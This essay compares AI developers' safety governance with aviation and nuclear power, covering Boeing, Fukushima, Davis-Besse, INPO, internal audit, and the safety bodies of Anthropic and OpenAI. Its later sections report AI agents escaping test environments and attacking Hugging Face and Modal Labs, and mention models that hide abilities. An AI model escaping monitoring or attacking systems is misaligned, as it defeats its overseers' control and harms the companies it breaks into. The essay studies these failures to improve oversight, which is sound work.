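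Official reviews in 2024 found wider problems at Boeing. An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture, and found that some staff doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing also failed 33 of 89 checks in a six-week FAA audit of the 737 line. In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the blowout was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also blamed the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems with how staff recorded the removal of parts.

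In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, equal to about 25 minutes of its 2024 revenue. Among other violations, the FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who did certification work to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague had decided that the plane did not meet the standards.

The blowout is better evidence for the governance explanation than the crashes are. Refitting four bolts takes minutes. Boeing had more than 5,600 unfilled orders for commercial planes, and Airbus could not have supplied most of those customers sooner. The pressure came from Boeing's delivery schedule and its need for cash after years of losses. Those losses began with the crashes, so competition with the A320neo may have contributed indirectly.

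Shareholders sued again over manufacturing and safety, and in August 2026 the court dismissed the whole case. In an account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Boeing's lawyers explain that directors are not liable if they reasonably believe they are fulfilling their duty of oversight. This standard tests the directors' good faith, so a board can meet it while the factory is still sending out planes with missing bolts.

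### Why Airbus did not have the same crashes

Airbus sold to the same airlines in the same years, and the A320neo had no comparable disaster. If competition were enough to cause one, Airbus should have been at similar risk.

But the two companies were in different positions. Airbus launched first, and Boeing was trying to catch up. In several of the race models described earlier, the player that falls behind gambles. Airbus also had an easier engineering problem, because the A320 is a newer design that sits higher off the ground and has more room for large engines. Because Airbus did not need a system like MCAS, it had nothing similar to hide.

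Airbus had governance failures too. In 2020 it agreed to pay €3.6 billion to settle investigations in France, Britain and the United States into bribes that helped it sell aircraft. Competition may therefore have worsened conduct at both companies, in sales at Airbus and in engineering at Boeing.

Comparing how each company responded to its first warning is somewhat fairer. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost altitude and several passengers went to hospital. Within a month, Airbus told airlines to correct the software or hardware on about 6,000 planes before flying them again. After the Lion Air crash killed 189 people, Boeing sent pilots instructions for handling the fault and started work on new software, but the MAX kept flying until after the second crash. Airbus had the easier decision, because most of its planes needed only a few hours' work and people in the industry remembered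 the MAX crashes. The FAA also let the MAX keep flying, even though its own analysis after the first crash predicted about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix.

### How aviation's safety institutions work

**Certification** takes place before a new type of plane can carry passengers. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on the rules that the design must meet.
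2. The manufacturer lists how each system could fail and classifies how bad each failure would be. If it would be catastrophic, the chance must be about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may be enough to cause it.
3. The manufacturer runs analyses, ground tests and flight tests, and FAA staff or authorised company employees check the results.
4. The FAA certifies the design and decides what training pilots need. It also approves the factory and each finished plane.

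Certification mainly reduces the competitive pressure to cut safety work. Airbus and Boeing both need a certificate to sell a plane, so neither can get ahead by skipping the tests. But certification still depends on the company's own judgement. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a faulty MCAS within about four seconds, so it classed the failure as less than catastrophic, which allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. An AI developer that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a danger threshold could likewise underrate the risk and justify weaker safeguards.

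The third step also depends on governance inside the company. The FAA has too few specialists to check everything, so it relies on manufacturers' employees, who know the plane best but depend on the manufacturer for their careers. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say over who does the checking and added penalties for managers who interfere. The 2025 finding about the employee under pressure shows that the problem continued after the law passed.

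The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents in the United States. It has been independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the company. It sends a team to the site, recovers the flight recorders, and lets the manufacturer, airline and unions contribute technical staff but not lawyers. Its board members then vote in public on the probable cause and issue recommendations. The FAA doesn't have to adopt these, but it must reply within 90 days.

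Investigation mostly addresses governance failures, because it uncovers information that managers missed or concealed. It also eases competitive pressure, since rivals learn the same lessons and can all make the same change. Its weakness is that it usually starts after people have died.

**Confidential reporting** is meant to catch problems before they cause accidents. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

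Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names and publish what is useful. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) argues that without such protection, people might hesitate to report and the industry would miss crucial information. The system also addresses failures of internal governance, because staff can report a problem even if their manager would rather not hear about it.

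**Shared data** lets airlines find dangers that none of them could see alone. In a programme that began in 2007, airlines pool flight records and staff reports, which the FAA has agreed not to use for punishment. Analysts look for patterns such as unstable approaches at one airport, and each airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing rivals' figures. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA also agree on joint safety measures, and by the FAA's count the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. These arrangements reduce competitive pressure, because an airline no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by reporting its mistakes or paying for a fix that its rivals lack. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exchange for AI.

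Even good data don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found 85 serious close calls between helicopters and commercial planes there over roughly the previous three years, in data the FAA already had. The FAA has no competitors, so this was a failure of governance at the regulator.

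### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hunt interviewed aviation experts for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) to find out whether competition was causing a race to the bottom as the industry adopted AI. He found limited evidence of one, and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Partly because of strict safety rules, companies had mostly invested in uses where a mistake would not bring down a plane. This supports the view that competition does less harm where an outside body sets a minimum standard. But the companies Hunt studied use AI under aviation's rules, and frontier developers have no such rules to slow them down. He also notes that AI systems change faster than aircraft and are harder to understand.

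Certification is harder when a technology changes quickly. The 737 MAX took more than five years from launch to approval, even though it was the twelfth variation on an old design. Savage wrote in 1996 that American airlines flew much the same planes as in 1980. Inspectors can learn the weaknesses of a machine that stays the same for decades, but a frontier model may be obsolete within months, and its successor may fail in new ways.

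Aviation also has many small failures to learn from. Between 1990 and 2007, the period of Madsen's study, US airlines had 915 accidents and 5,829 lesser incidents, and some of the accidents were as minor as a baggage cart hitting a plane. AI developers have plenty of minor incidents too, but they have no long series of catastrophes from which to learn which minor incidents come before one, and collecting such a series would do too much harm.

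Airlines lose surprisingly few customers after a crash, even though passengers can see crashes, which should give airlines a reason to be careful that AI developers lack. After a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, about one in three passengers who would have flown on that type avoided it for two weeks, but within eight weeks bookings had almost recovered. Rose reports that an airline's shares typically fell by just over 1% on the first trading day after a fatal crash. The manufacturer's shares fell much further after a DC-10 crash in 1979, but she thinks investors may have been reacting to the FAA's grounding of every DC-10 in the country. If she is right, visible accidents discipline companies mostly when a regulator can stop the product's use. Savage observes in a later study that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably what passengers value most.

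Pilots are also in a stronger position than safety staff at an AI developer. They share the passengers' danger, and the captain has the legal authority to refuse to take off. This authority is still hard to use under pressure. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, which was critical of deregulation, 10% of pilots said that airlines frequently pressed them to fly when legally required equipment was out of order, and another 40% said this sometimes happened.

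## What nuclear power shows

For most of its history, the nuclear power industry had hardly any competition. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that regulated utilities ran American reactors for the first four decades, and that most of them owned only one or two. Each utility sold electricity in its own territory at prices that public officials approved. Japan's utilities were regional monopolies, and the Soviet state owned its reactors. If competition were the main cause of weak safety practice, these organisations should have been unusually careful.

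The three best-known reactor accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, all happened at plants whose owners had little or no competition. But monopolies or states ran nearly all the world's reactors for most of that period, so any accident was likely to happen at one of theirs. Like the loss of Columbia, these accidents can't show whether competition would have made matters worse, but the sale of about half of America's reactors around 2000 provides some evidence.

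### Fukushima: a monopoly that knew the risk

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Its backup generators started, but within an hour a tsunami about 14 metres high came over the plant's defences and flooded most of the generators. Staff could not keep the reactors cool, and three melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), supplied Tokyo and the surrounding region. Large customers had been free to choose another supplier since 2000, but newcomers had won only a few per cent of the market.

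Japan's parliament set up an inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed it on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and on their "lack of governance". It found that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at the plant.

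In 2008, TEPCO calculated from a government body's earthquake forecast that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences assumed 5.7 metres. Executives asked a civil engineering society to study the method, which would take years, and ordered no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the new figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. The commission said TEPCO typically dealt with risk through delaying tactics of this kind, such as commissioning alternative studies and lobbying.

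A high seawall would have cost a great deal and taken years to build. Watertight doors and a spare power supply on higher ground would have cost far less, and TEPCO could have installed them without losing customers to a rival. But the company was under financial pressure after an earthquake in July 2007 shut its largest nuclear plant and led to its first annual loss in 28 years. The commission also found that as nuclear power became less profitable, TEPCO's managers put more emphasis on cutting costs, at the expense of safety.

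The regulator did little to counter this pressure. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission found that the regulator routinely asked the companies what they wanted before it made a rule. In one case it told them they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. When an inspector who had worked at Fukushima reported in 2000 that TEPCO was hiding damage to a reactor, officials gave the company his name.

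Another monopoly did better under the same regulator. Tohoku Electric ran the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. The company had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, and the plant shut down safely. The difference seems to come from how each company treated uncertain evidence about tsunamis, although Tohoku Electric made its choice before construction, when building on higher ground was much easier.

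Japan's criminal courts judged TEPCO's leaders less harshly than parliament's commission did. In 2019, a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of negligence because it did not think the earthquake forecast was reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant, and higher courts upheld the ruling. The courts were deciding criminal guilt, not whether a careful company would have fitted watertight doors.

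### Chernobyl: production targets without a market

Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had production targets to meet even though it had no competitors. Reactor 4 entered service in December 1983, in time to count towards that year's plan. No test had yet shown that its turbine, as it slowed down, could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators took over. The staff tried the test again on April 25, 1986, but the grid controller wanted the reactor's output for several more hours, so the night shift had to run the test. Early the next morning, with the reactor unstable and several safety systems off, the operators pressed the shutdown button and the reactor exploded.

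The shutdown made things worse, because the tips of the control rods briefly sped up the nuclear reaction as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983. Chernobyl's operators did not know how dangerous it was, so the accident involved a failure to pass on a warning as well as pressure to meet a deadline.

### American reactors that entered the market

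Around 2000, many American states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation.

Her method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the other reactors from the change at the sold reactors over the same period. If malfunctions fell from 2 a year to 1 at the sold reactors and from 2 to 1.5 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a fall of 0.5 a year. This removes the effects of national trends and of any fixed difference between the two groups, such as reactor design, but not the effects of other changes that came with the sale.

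In her own summary of the study, Hausman (2014) reports on four measures:

- unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator
- workers' exposure to radiation

All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though such events are rare and the estimates are imprecise. The sold reactors also increased their output by about 10 percentage points, so the declines did not come from running less.

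The improvement may be smaller than Hausman first estimated. Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods for unplanned shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved after the sales, but neither found that it got worse.

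Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is very expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor earns $700,000 a day more than it costs to run, and that a $1.5 million repair would remove a 10% chance of a 40-day breakdown. On average the repair saves four days of output, worth $2.8 million, so an owner who sells into the market makes it. A utility that can recover 70% of its lost income by charging its customers more would save only $840,000, less than the repair costs, so it has less reason to make the repair unless it can charge them for that too.

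A nuclear reactor's owner earns money by running it steadily for decades, and can't win the market by starting it up a month before a competitor. Commercial pressure improves safety as long as the faults that could lead to an accident also interrupt electricity sales.

Hausman doubts that this would be enough without a regulator, because limited liability weakens an owner's incentive to avoid a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at each plant and can shut down a reactor it considers unsafe, so poor safety becomes expensive for the owner long before an accident. Hausman also warns that the result might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, because its owner has less future income to protect.

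The sales also changed who managed the reactors. Davis and Wolfram describe substantial consolidation, as companies that specialised in nuclear power bought reactors from utilities that owned only one or two. More experienced management may therefore explain some of the improvement, which would make that part an effect of governance as much as of competition.

### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor

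None of Hausman's four measures directly captures the risk of a meltdown. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubing at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found by chance that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary by the US Department of Energy, the hole covered 20 to 30 square inches and went right through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to do so, still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

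Similar plants had already found cracked tubes, so in August 2001 the NRC had asked owners to check for cracks by the end of the year. Inspecting required shutting down the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC and FirstEnergy agreed on a February 16 shutdown. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the GAO, Congress's audit office, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

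This case shows that the commercial argument for safety fails when a precaution loses more output than it saves. In the earlier example, a precaution that saves four days of output on average is worth taking if the reactor can keep running. If it requires a five-day shutdown, the owner loses a day of output on average, and the more the owner earns each day, the harder it will resist. Only the harm to other people could then justify the shutdown, and the owner doesn't bear most of that harm.

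FirstEnergy badly misjudged even its own interests. It gained about seven weeks of operation, then lost two years and spent roughly $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity. It had plenty of warning. In 2000, staff found rust-coloured deposits on the lid but did not clean it completely, and by 2001 some air filters that normally lasted a month needed changing every other day. Staff could have cleaned the lid properly during the 2000 refuelling shutdown, so competition is a poor explanation for why they did not.

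Davis-Besse is not a direct counterexample to Hausman's findings either. Ohio had opened its electricity market in 2001, but FirstEnergy was an established utility that had not sold the plant to an independent owner.

The regulator also contributed to the failure. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit FirstEnergy's losses, although the NRC's chairman disputed this. The NRC did not consider FirstEnergy's organisational problems solved until 2009. A regulator that can shut down a plant may still hesitate if a shutdown would be expensive and the evidence of danger is uncertain.

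At a Senate hearing in 2004, the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, opposed a general rule on safety culture because it would draw the agency into managing the plants. A senator pointed out that the agency had already refused to let the Davis-Besse plant reopen until its safety culture improved. *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study by Stoneturn Consultants for a federal commission on nuclear waste, reprints the exchange.

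### Three Mile Island and the institute it produced

There had also been an incident at Davis-Besse in September 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that the same error could damage the core at another plant, but the company did not pass the warning on to the owners of its other reactors.

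On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor by the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The plant's owner was a regulated utility, and competition does not explain why the manufacturer failed to send a warning that would have cost it very little.

By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread such lessons. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. A team of about 20 people studies a plant's records for two weeks, then spends two weeks on site. Some team members are the institute's own inspectors, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other companies. The team examines the operating company's managers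 as well as its equipment. By 2010, the institute had made nearly 1,200 such visits, or about one to each plant every two years.

Inspections alone were not enough. James Ellis, then chief executive of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that after five years of inspections, some companies were still not responding to the institute's findings. The institute then made its reports blunter and gave each plant a numerical rating. It also stopped sending every report to the whole industry, so that staff would speak more openly.

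The institute's inspectors brief a company's chief executive in front of the managers responsible for the plant. Once a year, the chief executives of all the companies meet and discuss how every plant was rated. Insurance adds some financial pressure, because the reactor owners' mutual insurer covers only members of the institute and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

### Why peer pressure worked

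In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account, the political scientist Joseph Rees writes that the Three Mile Island accident taught plant owners that a disaster at one plant could ruin them all. A well-run company therefore had a financial interest in how the worst-run company behaved. By Ellis's count, the industry cancelled nearly 100 planned or unfinished reactors after the accident, though slower growth in electricity demand was also a major reason.

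Stoneturn Consultants report that Rees calls the annual meeting "management by embarrassment". The chief executives mostly knew one another, and they could order changes that a plant's safety staff could not. If a plant manager ignored the institute, it could appeal to the manager's superiors. The institute's board members came from the industry but rarely overruled its inspectors. Many of those inspectors had served in the nuclear navy, and company managers respected their technical authority.

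The best example of this pressure is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years and thought that the trouble began at company headquarters, but peer pressure failed until it could draw on the regulator's power. Trout, drawing on Rees, says that the institute had the owner's two top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

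The industry also created the institute partly to avoid stricter government rules. Japan's nuclear companies set up their own peer-review body in 2005, but the regulator behind it was much weaker, and TEPCO still left its Fukushima plant poorly protected.

Sharing the cost of accidents had not been enough to start this cooperation. As Trout points out, a 1975 change in the law already made every reactor owner contribute if an accident elsewhere caused very large losses, but the owners did not begin to police one another until after Three Mile Island. The contributions were small and far less of a threat than losing the chance to build more reactors, which may help to explain the delay. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total cover required by law at about $660 million, of which each reactor would have contributed at most $5 million.

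A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed them to settle before the public learned more.

### How much the institute improved safety

Ellis gave figures for a typical American reactor. In the early 1980s, it produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated running constantly at full power, and it shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010, it produced more than 91% and had no automatic shutdowns in a typical year. Workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

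These are large improvements, but the institute had an incentive to present them as its own achievement. Over the same years, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and consolidation may have improved management. Every American operator joined the institute, so there is no comparison group. Stoneturn also found that serious injuries and illnesses were a fifth to a fourth as common at nuclear plants as at fossil-fuel plants. But as Texas City showed, injury rates reveal little about the risk of a major accident.

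The corrosion at Davis-Besse is the clearest evidence of the institute's limits. It probably developed over several years, so under the usual schedule the institute's inspectors would have had more than one chance to notice the signs. Neither they nor the NRC's resident inspectors prevented it.

The ratings are still secret. In 1985, a review by industry leaders recommended naming both the best plants and those that needed special attention. The industry accepted all of the review's recommendations except that one. Stoneturn thinks that publishing the results would make the institute more powerful and the industry more credible. Secrecy encourages staff to talk openly, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether private embarrassment is enough.

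### Whether the same conditions hold for AI developers

AI developers have less reason than reactor owners to police one another, because they are direct rivals. Suppose an accident at one company leads to stricter rules and lost trust that cost every other company $2 billion. In 1979, a distant utility would have borne the full $2 billion, since it couldn't take over the other company's customers. An AI developer might recover $1.5 billion by winning business from its rival. It would still want to prevent the accident, but its net loss would be only $500 million.

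Peer inspection is also riskier for AI developers than for nuclear utilities. A utility lost little by showing a visiting engineer how it maintained its valves, but an engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI's unreleased models could learn methods worth billions of dollars. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem, but they would know less than a competitor's staff about how to run a frontier developer.

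The nuclear institute survived competition, keeping its members when about half of the country's reactors moved into competitive markets. But by then it was two decades old, and membership was a condition of insurance. The reactors also competed mostly with coal and gas plants, so learning from another reactor's mistakes gave nobody much of an advantage.

AI developers do resemble reactor owners in that their technology is similar from one company to the next. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models under test had attacked real systems, so what one company learns about containing a model should help the others. But companies can refuse to learn from one another. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that people in other countries commonly respond to a nuclear accident by insisting that they don't build their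 reactors that way.

Hausman's reason for expecting a commercial owner to be careful applies less well to AI. A reactor with a serious malfunction usually stops earning money, but a model that hides an ability or tries to escape its test environment may still write excellent software, so the developer can go on selling it.

The United States also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. Developers don't need an operating licence, so no agency can revoke one. An inspection body for AI could still embarrass a chief executive, but it would have less to threaten him with if he ignored it. Removing Peach Bottom's executives also required a board that could replace them. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls enough votes to block his removal.

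The leading AI companies have begun some cooperation without a catastrophe to prompt it, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Trout considers the Forum an early form of something like the nuclear institute, though with a very long way to go. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they use the examples of nuclear power and aviation to argue that such bodies can make good use of the companies' own expertise.

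The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have pushed the industry further in this direction. The agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and Axios quotes Altman as saying afterwards that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Three Mile Island had a stronger effect on reactor owners because it threatened the future of their whole industry. Even then, the institute took about five years to find a way to make careless companies respond, and frontier developers would release several generations of models in that time.

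## Remedies inside the company

A developer can fix its own governance without its rivals' agreement or a peer inspection body. It can give someone outside the product team the power to stop a test or a release, and have internal auditors report to the board. It can also set up a board committee with its own sources of information, protect staff who raise concerns, and change what it pays managers for.

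These measures address blocked warnings, powerless safety staff and passive boards. They do much less about the fourth failure, an owner nobody can check, because an owner with most of the votes can usually reverse them all.

### The power to stop

Stop authority gives safety staff the recognised power to halt a training run, test or release, not just a right to be heard. Its value depends on whether the work stays halted during a dispute, and on whether the executive who wants to go ahead can dismiss the person who objects.

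In June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a test but decided that the test did not need to stop. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity first unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The new default matters more than a faster shutdown, which would have made little difference in June because staff decided against stopping the test.

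Even in a close race, a company loses little by pausing one test for an afternoon, but it can lose much more by holding back a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive wrongly approves 30% of dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and that a safety officer errs at the same rates but independently. If both must approve, only 9% of dangerous releases get through, but the company holds up 19% of safe ones. Competition makes holding up safe releases more damaging to the company, so the chief executive has a reason to appoint an officer who tends to agree with him. If the officer always agrees, 30% of dangerous releases get through, as they would without the officer.

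The authority to stop work also does nothing if nobody recognises the danger. Every worker on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had that authority, but in April 2010 the crew misread a pressure test and carried on. The rig exploded, killing eleven people.

### Anthropic's governance terms

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives much of this work to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and release decisions, reviews major contracts and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Under version 3.4, the officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. It also does not require the officer to be independent. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan. As a co-founder, he has the standing to object, but he also owns a large stake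 in the company.

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Both bodies must also approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals already create. A second opinion is sensible here because a company in a race will find that argument especially tempting. But the officer interprets the policy, so management has much of the say over whether the argument was a major reason.

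Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose own work they might concern. Staff can now choose among recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer, and there must also be a way for reports about the officer to reach a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports and prompt notice of any the company confirms that involve a material safety risk.

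This channel covers only breaches of the policy. A tester who thinks a model is unsafe but agrees that everyone followed the procedure has no breach to report. Anthropic can also do more without breaching the policy now that it has dropped its promise to pause.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Anyone who signs such a clause may disclose that it exists, which OpenAI's old agreements prohibited. The promise does not cover confidentiality agreements, which can also stop people from raising concerns.

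The trust has gained the most. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. Because the trust's regular briefings come from management, the right to demand a review is its best way to find out what the briefings left out.

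Anthropic gives its complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for the company to publish a misleading version unnoticed. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

These remedies would not delay a model much, and the terms have so far stayed in place despite competition. Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason to drop its promise to pause, but it kept governance commitments similar to the old ones, and two months later it strengthened the trust's role.

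### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that developers should copy the "three lines" arrangement that is standard in other industries. The teams that build and run models manage the risks day to day. Safety and risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing what the company believes they are, and report to the board instead of to the managers they audit.

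An auditor can find gaps in safety practice without knowing more about models than the researchers do. In the spring of 2026, an auditor at OpenAI could have compared a list of every training run and test with a list of those the company was monitoring. The comparison would have shown that the company was not monitoring the tests from which the agents later escaped. Executives already had emails from two employees about weak monitoring, but an audit finding would also have reached directors, with a deadline for a reply.

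Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors good enough to spot bad practice. Capture is easier to prevent if the board hires the chief auditor and sets the auditor's pay.

Audits can give executives information that would otherwise not reach them, but someone still has to act on the findings. Audits reported problems at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion, but executives did not fix them in time. Competition should be a small obstacle to auditing, because auditors can work alongside a project without delaying it. Yet most of the frameworks that SaferAI rated received no credit for auditing.

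### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It now belongs to the nonprofit foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors of the commercial company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this the most important concession the two states won.

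The committee has used its power. Fortune (2025) quoted its chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that it could request delays, though he declined to say whether it ever had. Kolter later testified in the Musk lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that an internal body can slow a frontier developer while its rivals keep going. But we don't know how long the delays lasted, and they may have been short enough for management to accept easily.

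The committee's access to information looks weaker than its formal power, and it can't halt a test that it doesn't know about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff of their own for overseeing the company. No one outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the agents' earlier misbehaviour before the agents attacked Hugging Face. With a few technical staff, access to raw test results and a budget for outside experts, the committee would depend less on what executives choose to tell it.

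OpenAI has made several changes since the summer. The committee is overseeing the investigation of the attack, and Paul Christiano's arrival gives it a second member with deep technical knowledge. His appointment also appears to meet a requirement for another director who sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither the industry nor OpenAI is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he is unlikely to approve releases without scrutiny. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay out of all model evaluations there, so the government loses some of the expertise that OpenAI gains.

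OpenAI is also changing its safety rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's leadership approves or rejects safety recommendations and the committee oversees those decisions. The framework does not mention the power to halt a release, which the committee gained later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began revising the framework in August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. These documents would give the committee something to examine well before a release.

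*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a newspaper report that in July OpenAI broke up its team assessing catastrophic risks. The company disputes the report. The three safety researchers dismissed in October addressed their letter to the committee, among others. If their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, the committee has lost one of its few sources of information outside management. Four outside groups began assessments inside OpenAI in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access appears much more restricted than Altman had promised.

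A board body needs both direct power over releases and clear rights to information. OpenAI's committee has more direct power over a release than Anthropic's trust does, but the trust has clearer published rights to information.

Hospitals provide some evidence that board safety committees help. Joanna Jiang and colleagues found in 2009 that American hospitals whose boards had a quality committee tended to give better care and have lower death rates. But well-run hospitals may be more likely to have such a committee in the first place. Boeing's door-panel accident also happened more than four years after its board created a safety committee.

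### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, gives directors a reason to want to hear about problems. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders have been able to sue directors for breaching their duty of oversight. Directors breach this duty if, in bad faith, they make no effort to set up a system for reporting on the company's central risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

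The standard modern case on a board's duty of oversight is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received test results showing dangerous bacteria, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' case proceed. In 2023, a lower court held in a case about McDonald's that senior officers have this duty too, which would presumably require a safety officer to report serious warnings upwards.

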